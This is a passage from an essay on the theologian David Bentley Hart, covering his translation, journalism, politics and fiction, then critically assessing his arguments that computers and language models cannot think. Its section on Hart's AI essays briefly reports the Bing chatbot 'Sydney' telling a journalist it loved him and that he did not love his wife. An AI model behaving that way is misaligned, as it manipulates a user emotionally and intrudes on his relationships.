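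Other readers were more impressed. Johnson praised Hart's translation of the letters, especially his choice to write of the faithfulness *of* Christ where most versions have faith *in* Christ. In *The David Bentley Hart Translation of the New Testament*, Short (2020) quotes an endorsement from John Milbank, the theologian who influenced Hart's first book, calling the translation "a theological and ecclesial event of the first magnitude". Publishers Weekly's review, *The New Testament*, however, found the prose graceless and added that Hart almost cheerfully admits it.

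In 2022 the specialist journal *The Bible Translator* published two articles on the book in one issue. Marijke de Lang (2022) wrote the first, *David Bentley Hart's New Testament Translation*. The second, *What's New about David Bentley Hart's Translation of the New Testament* by Steve Berneking (2022), assessed the translation's effectiveness and what Berneking called its "affectiveness".

The second edition of Hart's *The New Testament* (2023) has a new preface, revised footnotes and more than a thousand changes to the text. When a newsletter reader asked him to summarize the changes, Hart apparently replied that he could only list them. At least two extend his treatment of *theos*. In John 10:33, Jesus's accusers now charge him with making himself out to be "a god", where the first edition had "God". In Philippians 2:6, Christ now exists "in a god's form", which matches the slave's form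 he takes in the next verse.

### The magazines and the newsletter

Hart reworked an essay from *Commonweal* for the introduction to his New Testament, and several of his other books began as magazine pieces. He wrote for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal, from 2003 to 2020, and for *The New Atlantis*, *Commonweal*, *Aeon* and others. He has also written about magic for *The Lamp*, a Catholic magazine. His subjects have included Nabokov, Baudelaire, baseball, a seventeenth-century treatise on fairies and, in 2011, Donald Trump and the devil. He once told the poet Michael Robbins that theology made up only about 30 percent of his published work.

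He collected many of the literary pieces in *A Splendid Wickedness* (2016) and *The Dream-Child's Progress* (2017). Since May 2021 he has written regularly for his subscription newsletter, *Leaves in the Wind*, where he also publishes conversations with other writers, including the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist and the novelist China Miéville. Another collection, *A Gathering of Leaves*, came out in 2026.

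Hart, who blames Mencken for his manner, describes a lifelong struggle to suppress his "assassin's smile" while he piles one abusive clause on another. He can also be cutting in very few words. Johnson had written that Hart sometimes misses the meaning of the Greek. In his letter, Hart first called himself a humble classicist among certified experts, then quoted the charge and added in brackets, "That is not possible." The boast is so large that it works as a joke at his own expense, and it makes Johnson look foolish for raising the matter. It doesn't show that Johnson was wrong, but Hart then gives his reasons word by word, and some of them are good. Johnson had complained that "blissful", which Hart uses instead of "blessed", suggests gurus and stoners. Hart agreed and said he had chosen it for that reason, because the Greek word means something closer to ecstasy than to contentment.

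Hart's best mockery is also his argument. Robbins's introduction to their Commonweal conversation quotes Hart's parody of Christopher Hitchens's case against religion. The parody is a syllogism with the major premise missing. The minor premise is that Timothy Dwight, an American clergyman, opposed smallpox vaccination, and the conclusion is that there is no God. Anyone who laughs has understood Hart's objection that the bad behaviour of believers cannot show that God does not exist.

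Matthew Walther, the founding editor of *The Lamp*, has called Hart "our greatest living essayist". The critic Martyn Wendell Jones conceded that Hart's style verges on the immoderate but found it generous, because Hart tries to make every sentence interesting. People he has written against like it less. In *A Lonely Hart*, published in First Things, a critic of his book *Tradition and Apocalypse* complained of "sesquipedalian name-calling" and listed examples, including "truculent", "incompetent" and "slovenly". He thought Hart's angry defence had only confirmed the review. Johnson, who had the last word in Commonweal, suggested that Hart's letter might be "an artful exercise in evasion". That seems unfair, since the letter contains many arguments, though its jokes are easier to remember.

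### Christian socialism

Hart is a socialist and thinks the New Testament gives Christians good reason to be socialists. He told Robbins that his greatest influence was probably the British Christian socialist tradition, which for him includes the critic John Ruskin, the bishop Charles Gore and the economic historian R. H. Tawney. This tradition does not fit American ideas of left and right. Ruskin was a Tory, and Tawney wanted to conserve small and fragile things, above all communities. Robbins warned that this sort of politics can turn into eco-fascism. Hart agreed that it can if people protect what is local by denying what is universal, but said that Tawney had avoided this by fighting for refugees. Hart calls his own country "the land where Christianity went to die" and thinks a creed of wealth, guns and patriotism now goes by the name of Christianity there.

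One aim of the translation was to make readers notice that Jesus told his followers to give up their possessions. Wills replied that older translations are just as clear about this and that Christians have preferred to ignore it. He also argued that the first Christians gave up their goods because they expected the world to end within their lifetimes. If so, their example is a doubtful guide to running an economy that has to last. Hart can point to later preachers such as John Chrysostom, who more than three centuries after Jesus was still telling the rich of Constantinople that they had no right to their wealth.

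### The fiction and Roland

Hart's first book of fiction was *The Devil and Pierre Gernet* (2012), a collection of stories. *Kenogaia* (2021) is a fantasy based on Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that typically held that a lesser power made the material world and keeps souls captive in it. Hart was well placed to write the book because he had paid close attention to Paul's cosmic rulers as a translator.

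*Roland in Moonlight*, also from 2021, developed from essays Hart wrote for *First Things*. Two from 2011 were about an invented great-uncle, Aloysius Bentley, and six from 2014 to 2016 were about his dog, Roland. The book places both characters in a loose version of Hart's own life and consists mostly of conversations between Hart and the dog. Roland is a philosopher of mind who argues, as Hart does, that materialists cannot explain consciousness. The novelist A. N. Wilson chose it as a book of the year for *The Times Literary Supplement*, calling it "probably the dottiest book of the year" and admitting that he kept going back to it. As philosophy, the book is limited because its two main speakers agree about materialism, so a materialist reader has to supply the objections.

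## How Hart came to write about mind and machines

Hart's argument that machines cannot think applies a much older argument against materialism. He had worked out most of it before chatbots could hold a conversation, and has changed little of it since.

*Intentionality* is the property thoughts have of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, even if the sky is clear. The term does not mean having a plan. In *The Experience of God* (2013), Hart calls it "the fundamental power of the mind to direct itself toward something". A reviewer for the Protestant website SharperIron, who quotes the phrase, found the book's pages on intentionality especially helpful.

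*Derived intentionality* is the meaning that a map, a book or a program has only because minds give it meaning. Ink on paper is about Paris only because people draw and read it as a map of Paris. Hart takes the phrase from the American philosopher John Searle.

*Functionalism* is the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince and avoid further harm. A machine could fit that description as well as an animal, so anything with the right functions would have a mind. Hart usually has a narrower version in mind, in which the brain runs something like a computer program and consciousness is an illusion the program produces. His ridicule of the illusion claim does not apply to the many functionalists who think pains and beliefs are real.

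### Before the chatbots

*The Experience of God* is mainly about what the major religions mean by the word "God". Its discussion of consciousness covers features of mental life that Hart thinks materialists cannot explain, including subjective experience, abstract concepts, reasoning and intentionality. He considers computers a bad analogy for the mind. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints in *materialism and the problem of mind*, he points out that a camera does not look at pictures and a television does not watch itself. In his view, software no more thinks than the minute hand of a clock knows the time.

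The Templeton Fellowship at Notre Dame gave him time to turn this into a larger project. The Templeton Foundation was paying for research on "the place of mind within nature". In his introduction to the March 2016 colloquium, which is on the NDIAS website, Hart said he wanted to reverse the phrase and ask about the place of nature within mind. He called the view he was working toward "theistic idealism". Idealists hold that mind is more basic than matter, and Hart added that every finite mind shares in God's. He told the participants he already knew that his book would end "mostly in the company of the mystics".

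He also gave them his reply to the idea that consciousness emerges once matter is complex enough. Hart accepts that wholes have properties their parts lack. No single water molecule is liquid, for instance, but anyone who knows enough about the molecules can work out why water flows. He thinks nothing about nerve cells could ever imply experience in that way, and that without such an explanation "emergence" is only a more polite word for magic. A year later, Hart (2017) presented the next stage of the project to scholars, artists and scientists in *Emergence and Formation*, a seminar at the institute.

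That summer, Hart's *The Illusionist* (2017) reviewed a book by Daniel Dennett, the best-known materialist in the philosophy of mind. Dennett held that evolution builds minds out of "uncomprehending competences", small abilities that work without understanding anything, and that enough of them, arranged in the right way, amount to understanding. He compared our impression of a conscious inner self to the icons on a computer screen, which let people use the machine without seeing its code.

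Hart accused Dennett of several fallacies, and he kept using two of them in his later arguments. The "pleonastic fallacy" is the belief that enough small steps can cross an absolute difference in kind, such as the difference between electrical events and experience. The "Narcissan fallacy" is named after Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection in Greek myth. Hart wrote that a computer is a wonderfully complicated abacus, and that people commit this fallacy when they mistake the human thought reflected in it for another mind.

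He admitted that this second charge does not refute Dennett, who would largely agree that computers only seem to be conscious and who thought the same of human beings. Hart answered that only a conscious mind can have an illusion. Dennett could reply that by "illusion" he means a false belief, which a brain can form without conscious experience. But a belief has to be about something, and Hart would ask how a piece of matter can be about anything. This is why he had told the colloquium that intentionality was perhaps "the problem of problems".

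The pleonastic fallacy, the mistake of thinking that small steps can cross an infinite distance, is a less useful idea than Hart thinks. Materialists deny that the distance is infinite, so Hart has to establish that first, and once he has, naming the fallacy adds nothing to his argument.

### A brain made of chips

David Chalmers is a harder opponent for Hart because he agrees that consciousness is real and is not physical. He still thinks a computer could have it, because he thinks consciousness depends on how a brain is organised and not on what it is made of. Hart's *Reality Minus* (The New Atlantis, 2022) reviews *Reality+*, in which Chalmers argues that people might one day move their minds into simulated worlds.

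Chalmers asks readers to imagine surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the patient behaves as before and keeps saying that colours look as bright as ever. If experience were fading, the patient would be completely wrong about it while reasoning normally about everything else. Chalmers finds that hard to believe, and concludes that the finished silicon brain would be conscious.

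Hart replied that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, since Chalmers treats the brain as a computer and neurons as its wiring. Real neurons grow, repair themselves and depend on enzymes, on the rest of the body and on its history. Hart expects that replacing them would be a slow suicide, in which the patient would become more and more deranged until no person was left, only a mass of circuits.

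These are good reasons to doubt that the surgery would work, but Chalmers stipulates that it does and asks what would follow. Hart mostly avoids the question. A year later he made it harder to avoid by granting that a machine with no mind might come to act just like a thinking agent. If so, a brain made of chips might act normally too, and Hart would have to accept the strange patient who loses all experience and never says so. But Chalmers's argument is about an exact working copy of a human brain. A chatbot isn't one, so even if Chalmers is right, his argument gives no reason to think that a chatbot is conscious.

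### Why Hart compares a computer to a book

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published a long exchange with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he did not really love his wife. The next day Roose reminded himself that it was not sentient, but he felt that AI had crossed a threshold. In his essay for *Psyche* that May, Hart found this reaction understandable but the conclusion wrong. He argued that an algorithm had become more flexible without becoming conscious. He made the same case at greater length in *The Pool of Narcissus*, published in Das Goetheanum. Several sentences in both essays come almost unchanged from his 2017 review of Dennett.

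The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Syntax (the rules for arranging signs) and semantics (what the signs mean) exist only in the activity of a mind.
2. A computer's physical states mean something only to the people who write or use its programs.
3. So nothing in the machine thinks, any more than a book does.

The first premise goes further than Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without understanding a word. The man has syntax but no semantics. Hart denies that a computer has even syntax, because a rule of grammar is a rule only for someone who already uses a language. He supports this with an objection to Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick, who trace human language to a single basic operation, "Merge", which joins two elements into a larger unit. Hart objects that Merge can operate only where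 there are already nouns, verbs and the rest of a language for it to join.

Rapaport (2017), a philosopher and computer scientist, holds the opposite view, that the right kind of syntax is enough for understanding. He argues that a mind has to represent things as well as the words for them. Meaning, ordinarily thought of as a relation between words and things, is then a relation among symbols within one system, and a computer could have such relations too. Hart would say that the word "represent" already presupposes a mind.

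Neither side can settle this dispute by defining terms. Even if Hart is right about Merge, his evidence concerns how human language could have begun and does not show that meaning could never arise in a physical system. If no physical system can have meaning of its own, then brains can't either. Hart accepts this because he thinks the brain does not produce the mind. A materialist will instead argue that people are physical and mean things, so some physical systems can have meaning of their own. Hart's first premise therefore depends on his whole case against materialism, and people who reject that case have little reason to accept the premise.

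The second premise is true of books, and Hart says that computers are like books even when they are running, because one mind puts meaning in and another takes it out. This fits a word processor well, but it is a weaker fit for a driverless car, whose computer registers a cyclist and brakes even if nobody ever looks at its data. A functionalist would say that the computer's internal state is about the cyclist because of what causes it and what it does. Hart would call this derived intentionality, since engineers built the car for a purpose.

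*Roland reflects on the implications of generative artificial intelligence on homo-digitalis* (De Bruin, 2025) quotes a passage from *Roland in Moonlight* about Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Roland, Hart's philosophical dog, says that the programmers' minds were the only ones at work in it. But the programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. They gave the machine its purpose and its rules, but they did not think of the winning moves.

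Even if a computer's symbols have no meaning of their own, it also does not follow that the computer feels nothing. Hart's conclusion requires that consciousness and intentionality always occur together. He says in *The Pool of Narcissus* that real intentions require awareness and that awareness probably always includes some intentionality, but he leaves the argument for another time.

### The gods discuss it

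Hart tried to supply the missing arguments in *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024), a dialogue among four Greek gods over six days. Psyche (the soul), Eros (love) and Hermes (language) speak for Hart, while Hephaistos, the blacksmith, defends materialism. The fourth day is about machines and the soul.

In the opening conversation, published separately in The Lamp as *The Irreducible*, Psyche has picked a rose after some hesitation. She noticed it, wanted it, weighed her reasons and then thought about what she had done. She concludes that no such process could have purely material causes, and that no machine has ever been conscious or ever will be. Hephaistos objects that this is a lot to conclude from picking a flower, and that it is dangerous to predict what future science will be unable to explain. Psyche answers that more data would not help, because scientific method excludes the first-person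 point of view by design, and even a complete record of someone's neurons would be made from outside.

This is probably Hart's best argument, and many nonreligious philosophers accept some form of it. It shows that a description of brain activity leaves out something about experience, but not which physical things have experience. If a complete description of a brain cannot show that the brain has experience, a complete description of a computer cannot show that the computer has none.

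Hart therefore needs another reason to rule machines out, especially as he believes that mind pervades nature. De Bruin, a South African theologian, accepts that we might learn something about God from rivers and trees, but uses Hart to argue against his colleague Dion Forster, who thinks an AI might one day be a fellow theologian. Hart thinks a tree is a better candidate than a computer, even though it has no brain, because a living thing is a unity from the start, while a machine is a set of parts that someone has put together for their own purpose. He thinks life and mind are ultimately the same thing. Eros adds that no machine "ventures out from itself in desire".

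Every mind we know of belongs to a living body. This is a reason to doubt that computers have minds, but it does not prove that they never could. Chalmers would say that the organisation matters, and that we have so far found it only in living things.

Reviewers have disagreed about how fairly Hart treats the other side. He writes that Hephaistos speaks for his own "doubts and hesitations". Worrell-Welch, in *A Philosophy to Generate and Sustain Better Societies*, admired the book but thought that Hephaistos rarely gets more than passing remarks. Robert Brennan was much harsher in The ISCAST Journal in 2026, complaining that Hart spends about a hundred pages attacking Dennett without making clear which of Dennett's works he means, and never properly explains the pleonastic fallacy. Brennan found the case for mind as a basic part of reality reasonable, but thought Hart often skipped steps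 in reaching his conclusions. Hart again defended idealism and the claim that mechanism could never explain consciousness in a February 2026 interview, You Tube Theology's *Why Materialism Can't Explain Consciousness*.

### Models that learn from data

In 2023 Hart wrote that all the meaning of a computer's code is in the minds of its programmers and users. Nobody writes a language model's knowledge of English line by line. Charles Carman, reviewing the 2024 book in The New Atlantis, explains how developers train one. The model processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts itself to predict each word from the words before it, so it comes to treat "shot" differently near "gun" than near "espresso". People then grade its answers, and it learns to give the kind they prefer. Training produces a huge set of numbers that no programmer chose, and researchers have to study the finished model to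 find out what the numbers do. If those numbers have any meaning, it was not in the programmers' minds first.

In *All Things Are Full of Gods*, Hart argues through Hermes that meaning increases as predictability falls, though he could instead say that the meaning came from the people who wrote the text. A repetitive sequence is easy to compress because a short instruction can produce a thousand copies of the same twenty numbers, but a random sequence cannot be shortened in this way. Hermes says that *Anna Karenina*, considered only as a series of letters, is "utterly random", although its meaning becomes more definite with every page. A language model works by finding predictable patterns, so on this argument it can produce only "a mere simulacrum of syntax and semantics". Carman concludes that a model will produce cliché if it sticks to its predictions and gibberish if it departs from them.

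The letters of *Anna Karenina* are not random, because spelling, grammar and subject matter make some continuations more likely than others. This is why ordinary compression software can shrink a novel to less than half its size. Hart is right that no short formula would generate the book, but a model can write something meaningful without one. Prediction also doesn't have to produce clichés. For example, keeping track of a mathematical proof helps a great deal in predicting its next line well.

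Carman also points out that a model would analyse nonsense just as it would analyse meaningful text. But a model that had analysed only nonsense could not answer questions about chemistry. Meaningful text has patterns that come from the world it describes, and a model can pick up some of them.

So Hart has only partly answered the objection. He has explained why he thinks learning from text captures the form of language and misses its meaning, but he has not shown that the states a model acquires by learning cannot be about anything. He comes closest in his review of Dennett, where he allows that natural selection might preserve a useful association between an animal's behaviour and its surroundings, but denies that such an association is a sign. One could argue the same about training, but the argument would again rest on his first premise, that signs need a mind already there to interpret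 them.

### Power without a conscience

Hart does not find his own conclusion reassuring. He sees no obvious limit to how effective, or how apparently independent, derived intentionality could become. A machine might act so cleverly that it might as well be an agent of enormous intelligence, and if it then "decided" to harm people, it would have no conscience to appeal to. He compares AI with printing, which changed politics and society immensely even though books do not think. In *The Pool of Narcissus* he also says there are very plausible reasons for the columnist Ezra Klein's fears about fast-growing capabilities and about companies and countries racing one another.

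Hart is right that a machine does not need to be conscious to be dangerous, but he puts too much weight on its lack of consciousness as the reason to fear it. Plenty of conscious people have ignored pleas for mercy. And if designers can give a machine derived purposes, they can also try to give it derived restraint, so that it stops when someone pleads with it, whether or not it understands. Their methods for doing this are unreliable, which is a better reason to worry.

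Hart also fears that people who see their minds as computers will come to live like parts of one, even if machines never get out of control. The long coda to *All Things Are Full of Gods* is about this. Hart writes there that people seek company in their technology, a thin reflection of their own intelligence, because they have stopped listening to the natural world. Brennan thought the coda might be the best part of the book.

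The models of 2026 prove new theorems and complete long software projects with little help. Hart has already granted that a mindless machine might do such things, so these abilities do not refute his claim that the models are not conscious, nor do their mistakes support it.

Their successes do count against something Hart wrote in 2022. In his review of Chalmers, he listed the mind's openness to novelty among the things that no algorithm could even simulate, and he said that people can make discoveries for which no algorithm could prepare them. A program that finds a proof nobody had thought of is at least simulating discovery. Hart can fall back on his 2023 position that the machine only appears to think, but then he can no longer use discovery to tell a mind from a machine. He has to rely on experience itself, which Psyche admits nobody can observe directly even in another person. We assume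 that other people have it because they behave as we do and have bodies like ours. Machines now share much of that behaviour, though they learned it from us, and they have none of the biology.
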